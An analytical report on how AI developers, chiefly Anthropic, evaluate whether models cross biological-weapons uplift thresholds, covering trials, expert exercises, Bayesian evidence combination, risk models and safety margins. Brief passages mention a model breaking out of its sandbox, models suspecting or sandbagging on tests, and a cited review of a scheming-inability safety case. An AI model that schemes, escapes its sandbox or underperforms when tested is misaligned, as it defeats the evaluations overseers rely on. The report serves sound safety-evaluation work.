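Some of the earlier evidence came from trials in which experts used a model to write a virology protocol, a full set of laboratory instructions. These trials were separate from the planning trial with novices. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol. According to *Section 2*, the average was 5.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and 4.3 for those using Mythos Preview. Nobody using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol.

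The newer Opus model did slightly worse than the older one, so a new release doesn't always mean more help. The fall to 4.3 is harder to interpret. One critical failure is presumably enough to ruin a protocol, so the share of protocols with none matters more than the average. If failures occurred independently and at random, an average of m failures would leave a share of e⁻ᵐ with none:

- 0.14% at an average of 6.6
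- 0.37% at 5.6
- 1.4% at 4.3
- 14% at 2.

Under this rough statistical model, faultless protocols were ten times as likely with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, but still very rare. If the average number of failures fell by the same amount again, to 2, faultless protocols would be fairly common. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make faultless ones more common than the statistical model predicts for any given average. Even so, the trial is reassuring about Mythos Preview. The writers had scientific training, and both they and the AI model missed these mistakes. A world-leading specialist would presumably have caught many of them.

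In a separate trial, participants used Mythos Preview to develop catastrophic scenarios. No plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

### From helping to substituting

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for capable attackers, covering models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the test has since changed from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

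The new wording took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic said the change would better track the threat it was concerned about. Two weeks later, it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5, in which it judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but does not cross CB-2. Uplift of that kind looks very much like a crossing of the old threshold, at least on the question of help.

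There is a fair case for asking instead whether a model can substitute for a specialist. Even statistics software significantly helps a biologist, so every capable model would pass a threshold based on significant help, and a developer couldn't use it to decide when to act. A team that is short of one specialist also gains most from a model that can do that specialist's job, so asking about substitution directs attention to the bottleneck.

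Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. For example, a state programme may already employ the specialist. If a model made that programme three times as likely to succeed, it would triple the danger from the programme without replacing anyone. Such a case is plausible, since Anthropic itself thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

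The timing also bothers Mowshowitz. He thinks developers should sometimes relax their rules, but that they should need much stronger reasons when a decision is pending, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a crossing doesn't count. The dates don't prove that Anthropic rewrote CB-2 with Mythos 5 in mind, though it probably had early results from the model by then. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act on an obvious danger even when a model technically falls short of a threshold. Anthropic did something like this in June, when it added new blocks on biology requests to the public version of a model it had just judged to be below CB-2.

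### The crop disease exercise

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross CB-2 came from a harmless exercise that Anthropic describes. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading ones, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the results.

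Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) even if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the result doesn't show that generalists are better. But CB-2 doesn't require them to be better; the worry is that they become equal to specialists. Suppose instead that each specialist team were three times as likely as each generalist team to come first, and likewise for second place among the remaining teams. Generalists would then take the top two places only 4.5% of the time (3/12 × 2/11). The result is therefore about 4.4 times as likely if specialists have no advantage as it is if they have one this large, which is moderately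 strong evidence for such a small exercise.

Every team used the model, so the result doesn't show that the model removed the specialists' advantage. Specialists may have had little advantage on this task anyway, or the partners who knew how to use the model may have contributed most to the teams' performance.

The graders also estimated how long the work would have taken without AI tools. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5. The teams had two days, which implies a speed-up of about 36 times on the average estimate and 20 times on the lowest. These figures rest on guesses, because nobody did the same work without AI tools for comparison.

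In a second exercise, closer to the actual danger, five teams used Mythos 5 to construct catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least at acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps when stress-tested. Like the first exercise, this one had no comparison group working without the model. The matching chemical trial did, but it compared seven chemists using the model with only three using just the internet.

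### Tests on biological sequences

Anthropic also used two automated tests that it developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In the first, a model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5 did better on average than three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. In one of its eight attempts, it designed a better sequence than any of them had.

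In the second test, models predict which modified versions of a harmless virus shell, of a kind used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten the reference score, which comes from a simple use of a specialised protein model. When the testers supplied misleading training data from a different type of shell, the other models tended to rely on it and did worse than they had without it, while Mythos 5's performance stayed about the same. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

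Anthropic calls the abilities in both tests necessary but insufficient for designing novel sequences or viral shells. Models now pass both tests, so, like the troubleshooting tests at the lower threshold, they can do little to show that a model is below CB-2. That case has to rest on how human experts judge the model's work.

### Anthropic's reasons for saying no

Anthropic gave two main reasons for its June judgement. First, the model was weak at open-ended ideas. It reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. Second, it had poor strategic judgement. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes continuing even after it detected a flaw, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project.

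The second reason seems more convincing. Much of a leading specialist's value comes from knowing which plans will fail, so a model that notices a flaw and continues anyway is a poor replacement. The strength of the first reason depends on how new the work has to be. A model's lack of originality might not hold back a team that needs only an unusual combination of published methods.

Anthropic added that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts. The need for expertise and skill is reassuring about novices, but much less so about the well-funded team in CB-2, which could hire somebody who is good with language models. Anthropic also thinks better software and instructions could probably reduce two of the faults its experts found,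 invented citations and a tendency to lose track of constraints in long sessions.

These reasons support a narrower conclusion than "not crossed" might suggest. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but that it can't in most. Anthropic also had no way to test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so the experts who thought poorly of some of them could have been too harsh or too generous.

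Mowshowitz doubts that a model's poor strategic judgement is much protection. If a team is stuck because it lacks one specific piece of knowledge, a model could supply it in a single exchange. That could make the project many times as likely to succeed, even if the model has no sense of strategy.

### The odds in the August Risk Report

On 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report that covered its models up to mid-July. By The Next Web's account, the company kept to its June position that models may give significant uplift without meeting the new wording. The report also put rough numbers on the danger from novel weapons, which Mowshowitz relays:

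- a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds in creating something much worse than COVID-19
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape.

Multiplying these inputs gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor per decade. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten such actors. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low. He argues that large states would be more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that a 5% to 20% chance of use or escape looks optimistic given the history of accidents.

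He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. At the top of Anthropic's range, a model that doubled the chance of success would raise the total from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. If better odds also led twice as many actors to try, the total would rise to 1 in 12.5. The arithmetic is the same whether the model replaced a missing specialist or made an existing one faster. A model could therefore add a lot to the danger and remain below CB-2 as Anthropic now words it.

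### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed CB-2 but found the evidence thin. The judgement depended mostly on subjective grading, possibly by fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few graders, replacing one lenient expert with a strict one could change the overall impression.

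The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. Mythos 5.1 could use one million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price, while each person it competed against had two to three hours of highly paid time. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Because models often do better on hard problems with more computation, the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the token limit or show how the score changes with it. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had arranged one for some other risks.

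Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* lists the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers that had Mythos 5.2's underlying model before release. Frontier Design had run the crop disease exercise. Their involvement is an improvement only if at least one of them examined the CB-2 judgement itself, rather than just running an exercise. Anthropic also found that the new model was more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes a weak performance slightly less reassuring.

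### The Mythos 5.2 exercise

In November 2026 Anthropic reported on a larger exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write a technical report with help from Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned phages and another rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Expert graders scored the reports and estimated how long it would take to reproduce them without the model. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in his review of the system card.

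| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without Mythos 5.2 | 15 working days |
| The same estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.4 working days |
| Phage participants who called the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The rise from 8.4 to 15 days suggests that teams did nearly 1.8 times as much work in two days with Mythos 5.2 as with Opus 5.5. Some of that increase could be noise, since the estimates in the crop disease exercise differed by more than a factor of two. June's tasks were different, so the drop from 72.5 days to 15 doesn't mean that the newer model helped less.

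The participants' answers add little to the graders' estimates. If a report would take 15 working days without the model, nobody could write it unaided in two. The same is true of the 8.4-day reports, so participants using Opus 5.5 could reasonably have given the same answer. The question was also about speed, whereas CB-2 is about whether a team could do the work at all without recruiting a specialist. A team with millions of dollars can usually wait a few extra weeks. Speed matters more if the saving recurs at every stage, because a project that would have taken ten years might then take two.

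The feasibility scores are the best evidence that the model has not crossed a threshold. After teams had spent two days with the most capable Claude model, graders rated no team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team of phage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score, which suggests that knowing the field still helped. In the earlier exercise, in June, the generalists had done better. Neither exercise is large enough to establish whether experts still have an advantage.

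Anthropic's explanation for the low scores was much the same as before. It found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but with "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited work that was only superficially relevant, overestimated how new a small variation was, and misjudged which technical details mattered. The teams also reported significant practical problems that came from the products and tools around the model, not necessarily the model itself. To the extent that these problems lowered the scores, a determined team could do better by building better software.

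### What number would have counted?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up and then decides by feel, without having said what number would have triggered the threshold. He thinks this has usually led to good decisions. However, he expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he isn't convinced that these exercises would reveal that in advance.

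Anthropic's general defence is that it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and this is partly convincing here. If it had set a trigger in June of, say, 50 working days saved, Mythos 5 would have crossed it and the more capable Mythos 5.2 would not, only because the task had changed. The share of participants who call a task impossible would be no better as a trigger, since it is already above 80% and depends more on the time limit than on the model.

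A trigger based on feasibility would make more sense. Anthropic could state that it will treat CB-2 as crossed if teams without a specialist average, for example, at least 6 out of 10 on a fixed set of tasks. That would still leave room for judgement about the tasks and the graders, but outsiders could see how close a model was to the threshold and whether Anthropic had changed it.

The number would need a human benchmark, though. If graders would give a 9 to a plan that a world-leading specialist wrote in the usual amount of time without AI, then a best score of 3 is far below specialist level. If they would give that plan only a 4, because designing something new in biology is hard for everyone, then teams using Mythos 5.2 are already close to that level.

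## Why no single result settles the question

In late 2026, an evaluator assessing a leading model has high scores on virology questions, a laboratory trial in which older models made no clear difference to novices, and expert exercises with mixed results. This evidence conflicts, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each result.

Some developers now say that one result isn't enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-participant trial that compared how much two models helped novices plan work on a known dangerous virus. The models were Beam, which is new, and Kimi K3, an existing model whose files anyone can download. With so few people, one unusual submission could noticeably shift a group's average, and Beam's developer treats the trial as only one piece of evidence. The trial also measures only how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3 does, not whether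 Beam is dangerous.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine results. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that the model has crossed the threshold divided by the chance that it hasn't. Each new result multiplies the odds by

(chance of this result if the model has crossed) ÷ (chance of this result if it hasn't).

Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 30%, or odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43. The model then passes a nearly saturated test that 95% of models above the threshold and 80% of models below it would pass. The odds rise to 0.43 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.51, which is a 34% chance.

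A trial with novices then finds no significant effect. The trial had 30% power, so it would have missed a dangerous model's effect 70% of the time. If the model were harmless, the trial would have found no significant effect 95% of the time, since such trials usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The odds that the model is dangerous fall to 0.51 × (0.70 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.375, or a 27% chance.

| Result | Chance of it if the model has crossed | Chance of it if the model hasn't | Chance of a crossing afterwards |
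|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | – | – | 30% |
| Pass on a nearly saturated test | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Then no effect in a trial with 30% power | 70% | 95% | 27% |
| Or no effect in a trial with 90% power | 10% | 95% | 5% |

After a question set and a trial that may have taken a year, the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model crosses the threshold has fallen from 30% to 27%. If the trial had had 90% power, the same finding of no significant help to novices would have lowered the estimate to about 5%. A headline reporting that finding would be the same in both cases.

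Weak results also do little to narrow earlier disagreements. A sceptic who first put the chance of a crossing at 10% would lower it to 9% after the pass and the weaker trial, while a worried colleague who started at 60% would lower it to 57%. With the stronger trial, they would end at about 1% and 16%, so they would still disagree, but both would think a crossing unlikely.

All of this assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the model has crossed the threshold. Among models that have crossed, those that pass the test must be no more likely than the others to show an effect in the trial, and the same must hold among models that haven't. Real tests often break this assumption because they measure nearly the same thing. If a model passes five tests like the one above and an evaluator counts them separately, the estimated chance of a crossing rises from 30% to 50%. If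 the five tests are close copies of each other, the estimate should still be about 34%.

Two evaluations can also agree because they share a fault. A model that refuses too much, or that holds back because it recognises a test, could do badly on the question set and also give poor help in the trial. The evaluator would then see two reassuring results with a single cause. Similarly, if the same few experts grade two exercises too strictly, both results could be falsely reassuring.

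The probabilities needed to combine results formally are also hard to estimate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers tried to weigh the evidence this way when they examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers. They valued the exercise because it forced them to look at each item from several angles, but they found the outputs of little direct use because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would hold in real use, and no formula for combining results can settle that. Evaluators of biological tests face the same disputes.

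Evaluators may do best to use Bayes' rule as a check on their reasoning. They don't yet know what a result means if they can't say how likely a dangerous model would have been to produce it.

### Cybersecurity has data that biology lacks

Even a firm conclusion about a model's abilities wouldn't show how much harm to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. Thorough studies are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what they can include. Most evaluations look at one tool at a time, although an attacker might use several AI systems together. The report concludes that it is unclear whether today's evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

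Cybersecurity shows what better evidence would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute records how many of the 32 attack steps a model completes on the simulated company network where Claude Mythos Preview completed six attacks out of ten. Anterola and colleagues list the averages: 1.7 steps for GPT-4o in 2024 (with a tenth of the later computing budget), 11 for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 22 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone following these averages could see models getting closer to a full attack well before any of them completed one.

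Anterola and colleagues propose making this a minimum standard for all companies. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. Their statistical rule would require only one complete attack. GPT-5.5 completed two out of ten, so both it and Mythos Preview would have reached that threshold in April 2026.

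Cybersecurity also has real incidents. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. One estimate puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other numbers in their cyber calculation are their own assumptions, but new data on attacks can show when those assumptions are wrong.

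Biology has almost no comparable events, so nobody can observe how often attacks succeed or how many people they kill. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, describes several cases in which people reportedly tried to use chatbots for dangerous biological work. It is unclear whether the chatbots' answers made any difference, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. Anterola and colleagues conclude that estimates for each stage of a biological attack are structured expert opinion, which nobody can check without real attacks to compare them with.

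Experts can still estimate how likely a person with a given background would be to complete a particular stage, and compare their estimates with trials on harmless material. But a trial can only correct the estimates for the stages it covers, and it may come too late for current models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 meeting where a participant pointed out that research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The meeting's participants thought a lack of evidence was the main constraint on reducing the risk. The report warns against being too confident that impressive answers will lead to real ability, or that today's obstacles will last.

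### The missing test

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network. It would have to be unsaturated, be validated across companies, and cover the whole attack chain. In July 2026, they found that no test met all three conditions. The table simplifies their assessment of the main candidates.

| Test | Unsaturated? | Validated across companies? | Covers the whole chain? |
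|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No, mainly one stage |
| ProtocolQA, without answer options | Barely | Yes | No |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | No, OpenAI only | No |
| RNA design test | Yes | No, Anthropic only | No, one stage |
| Anthropic's expert trials | Not applicable | No, Anthropic only | Nearly |

Anthropic's expert trials come closest to covering the chain, but outsiders can't repeat them, and the results are hard to interpret. Experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well on a protocol as those without it, and experts using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as well. Both results are below 2, the ratio Anthropic had set as a signal of concern. But Anthropic published no confidence intervals, and with small groups the true ratio for Opus 4.5 could easily be on either side of 2.

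At least for the lower threshold, the lack of an accepted way to find out whether a model meets it matters more than the differences in wording between companies' definitions. Evaluators would still have this problem if every company adopted the same definition.

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold to work towards, though nobody can apply it yet. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage of the chain. A computer would then draw thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculate the uplift across the whole chain for each one. The model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplifts were above a level fixed in advance, for example 2. A level of 2 would mean acting when there is at least a 10% chance that the model doubles an attacker's probability of success.

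The gains would also have to occur in the bottleneck stages, which are mostly physical, so help with information alone couldn't trigger the rule. Expert-level scores on question sets would be necessary but not sufficient.

The rule is more cautious than it may look, because uncertainty alone can trigger it. The Active Site laboratory trial is a rough example. Access to models made novices an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is about 1.9. The trial would therefore have come close to triggering the rule if it had covered the whole chain, even though it found no significant benefit.

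A larger trial would narrow the range of estimates, so a developer with a harmless model would have a reason to pay for one. But much of the input would come from expert panels, and an overconfident panel would narrow the range without adding any evidence. Anterola and colleagues want a standard procedure for questioning experts, along with training in how to express uncertainty.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

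*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most complete public attempt to estimate how much harm a test result implies. The report, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit, covers only outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people and are started deliberately by an individual or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

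In a qualitative study, Righetti drew on case studies, earlier research and expert interviews to identify three obstacles to such an attack: finding a pathogen that would spread, doing the laboratory work, and carrying out the operation without being stopped. For each obstacle, he set out experts' arguments on both sides about how hard it is to overcome, and specified a test result that would show AI had made it easier. For laboratory work, that result is a randomised trial in which models increase the share of science graduates who complete a virology protocol within three months by 10 percentage points.

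This method can take in details that are hard to put into numbers, such as why most terrorists prefer simpler weapons. But two readers could accept every argument and still disagree tenfold about the danger. So Righetti also built a quantitative model, which multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
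- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

He estimated the first four separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, science graduates and everyone else. His baseline is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic per year and about 2,000 expected deaths. If AI reached his levels for both laboratory and operational help, and nobody took further precautions, the chance would rise to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000. These death figures are averages over many possible years, nearly all with no deaths and a few with millions.

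The 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year for the higher figure and from 146 to 35,000 for the baseline. Most of the uncertainty is about things that affect both figures alike, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean AI might make no difference.

### Which premises drive the estimate

A trial would measure only part of the increase that Righetti estimates. The table multiplies his central values and changes the assumptions one group at a time. Its results differ slightly from those of his simulations.

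| Assumptions | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success among science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| It also rises from 20% to 40% among PhD biologists and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else | 0.69% |
| Twice as many people without such PhDs try | 1.1% |

Only the second row uses the result of the trial, and it accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest comes from reasonable guesses about people the trial didn't include and about how potential attackers would respond to better odds. These shares would change if the assumptions came in a different order, because the quantities multiply. Operational help adds nothing because Righetti had already assumed that people who can do the laboratory work are unusually capable, so he leaves the operational success rate unchanged.

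Intent is probably the weakest premise. In Righetti's analysis, past cases suggested that about 0.01 per million science graduates would attempt a biological attack each year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1 per million. Survey answers from experts and forecasters ranged as high as 100 per million. He chose 0.03 per million. If the true figure for every group were ten times his estimate, the chance of an epidemic would also be about ten times as high, and no test of an AI model would reveal the error. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they publish little.

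The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is also uncertain. Righetti estimated it at about 20%, relying heavily on private conversations with experts. In his survey, answers to a closely related question split into two groups, so a middle value may reflect almost nobody's view.

Some premises matter much more in combination. Righetti found that if only the laboratory success rate among science graduates rose, to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates who make an attempt rose, to one in a million, they would stay below 33,000. If both rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. An evaluator who studies ability and intent separately could therefore find each result tolerable and miss most of the danger.

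Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's draft and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year without AI help to 0.6% with it, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but reading his draft first probably drew the reviewers towards his numbers. Their uncertainty also grew with each step away from the laboratory, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

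Developers can't use estimates with ranges this wide to determine whether a model is just above or just below a threshold. The estimates are more useful for deciding what size of effect would matter. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and argues that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If he is roughly right, a gain of 10 percentage points in laboratory success is large enough to justify stronger safeguards, even though most novices would still fail.

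### Can several weak tests rule out a crossing?

Weak tests can, in principle, add up to strong evidence. If ten trials like the one above, each with 30% power, all find no effect, each result multiplies the odds that the model has crossed the threshold by 0.74. An evaluator who started with a 30% chance of a crossing would end at 2%. A single trial with 90% power that found no effect would leave the chance slightly higher, at 4%.

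Pooling the participants from all ten trials would work even better, because trials that are each too small to detect an effect can easily be large enough together. In this example, the pooled data would reveal the effect well over 95% of the time. Counting ten "not significant" results discards most of that information.

The tests don't have to be strong at every stage of the attack chain, because an attack fails if any one stage fails. Suppose an evaluator thinks that, at each of four difficult stages, there is a 60% chance that the model gives enough help. If those chances are independent, the chance that it gives enough help at all four is about 13%.

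A developer can set out such reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes such a case for the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. A good biological safety case could use question sets, novice trials and expert reviews, each chosen to make up for weaknesses in the others.

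The Active Site trial was too small to exclude a doubling of novices' success rate, but it can still help rule out a larger effect. The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points below the internet group's, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference reaches only about 7 points in the models' favour, less than the 10 points in Righetti's scenario. Although the tasks weren't identical and Active Site's participants had eight weeks instead of three months, the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give help on that scale. Doubling a low success rate can be hard to detect and still add fairly little danger, so a small trial may be enough to rule out the increases that matter.

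The argument becomes much weaker when the tests can share a fault. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, there is a 20% chance that a fault such as poor elicitation hides the danger in all ten trials. If all ten showed no effect, the chance that the model had crossed the threshold would then be 9% instead of 2%. Even an unlimited number of trials of the same kind couldn't bring the chance below about 8%, so one test with a different weakness would help more than repeating them.

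If the same general ability makes a model useful at all four difficult stages, the chance that it gives enough help at every one could be close to 60% instead of 13%. An attacker may also have another way past the stage the evaluator is relying on.

A safety case also adds assumptions, and all of them have to hold. A developer might need to show that its tests cover the right tasks, that elicitation was good enough, that the participants resembled real attackers and that the results apply to the version it will release. If confidence in each of these four claims is 90%, multiplying them gives 66% confidence in the whole argument. A more cautious method adds up the four 10% doubts, which leaves 60% confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes more flexible methods that allow for claims that depend on each other. It also cites Bloomfield and Rushby, who would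 use such numbers mainly for less critical systems because confidence in evidence and assumptions is subjective.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a developer arguing that its model lacks a dangerous ability must first justify which abilities it tested and where it set the thresholds.

Several weak tests can together rule out a crossing if they fail in different ways, apply to the current model and look for an effect large enough to detect. The evidence on mid-2025 models came fairly close to ruling out large gains in novices' laboratory success. Ruling them out is much harder for the leading models of late 2026, because these models pass the question sets and the only large laboratory trial used models more than a year older. Ten new trials as expensive as Active Site's would cost $19 million, and newer models would probably replace the ones under test before the results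 came out.

The case is also difficult at the upper threshold, where Anthropic's evidence consists mostly of exercises scored by expert graders. More exercises with the same graders would do little to protect against errors in how they judge feasibility. It would help more to have them grade work by world-leading specialists without telling them who wrote it, because this would show whether they can recognise the level of ability that the threshold describes.

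## Allowing for the next model: test intervals, margins and forecasts

Even a good trial tests a model that its developer may be about to replace. To act before a model crosses a threshold, a developer can test often, forecast what the next model will be able to do, or leave a safety margin between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. The earliest of the policies was the most exact about how to do this.

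### Anthropic's first rule

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, tied testing to "effective compute", which is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. A better training method therefore counts as extra computation. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The tests were to trigger below the dangerous level, and Anthropic aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute.

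The margin had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute, danger begins at 6, and a model is tested again after each fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model is tested at 0.99 units and narrowly avoids triggering the test. The next test, at 3.96 units, triggers while the model is still below the dangerous level. The remaining factor of about 1.5 in compute allowed training to continue while the testers worked. With an eightfold interval, the same model could have reached 7.9 units before its next test.

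If a test triggered before stronger security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would immediately lock down access to its files, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Before each training run, Anthropic would also forecast how likely the new model was to reach the next level, but only to inform its leaders.

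*Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes how the company used the intervals. Anthropic tested models that had reached four times the compute of the last one tested, including during training, and retested its most capable model every three months.

The rule's weakness is that it measured the margin in computation, while the danger depends on ability. Nobody knew how much a sixfold rise in computation would increase biological ability. If ability rose smoothly and slowly, the margin was generous, but a sudden gain could have used up all of it between two tests. Gains that the compute measure missed would also have reduced the margin. If better software around the model had helped as much as another doubling of computation, the model at 3.96 units would have performed like one at 7.9.

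### Why the numbers went

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold compute interval between tests but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. Anthropic later explained that the shorter cycle had led its teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

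Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold. The model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available ways of improving finished models advanced surprisingly fast. Testers made some allowance for the possibility that someone would fine-tune or steal the model in the following months. They also had to forecast informally how the model's results would change before the next full round of tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

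That last provision is sensible, because it shortens the interval where a mistake would matter most. Dropping the sixfold figure was also reasonable, since it suggested a precision that nobody had. But the developer can interpret "sufficiently far" however it needs to when it wants to release a model. If it had fixed a number in advance, even a crude one, a change of mind would at least have been visible.

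The version in force since July 2026 has neither a compute interval nor a numerical margin. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The separate analysis matters because Anthropic released four Mythos models between April and November 2026, two or three months apart.

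A model that Anthropic uses only internally can also require a separate analysis within 30 days because of misalignment or automated research, but not because of biology. Leaving out biology is defensible as long as nobody steals the model's files, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach. Anthropic also says that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. It says this only about automated research, but the case for such thresholds in biology looks at least as strong.

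### How wide should a margin be?

A margin has to cover both the error in measuring today's model and the improvement in the next one. In an invented example, the threshold is 100 on a scale of ability, and today's model scores 80, with a standard error of 5. Each new model adds 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6, because some releases improve much more than others.

The best guess for the next model is therefore 88. If the two uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves, they combine to

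√(5² + 6²) ≈ 7.8 points.

The threshold is 12 points above the best guess, or about 1.5 times this spread, which gives a 6% chance that the next model crosses it.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model adds 25 points instead of 8, with the same spread. After a jump like that, the best guess would be 105 and the chance of a crossing 74%. The overall chance becomes

0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.74 ≈ 0.13,

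or 13%. More than half of it comes from an event that happens one time in ten.

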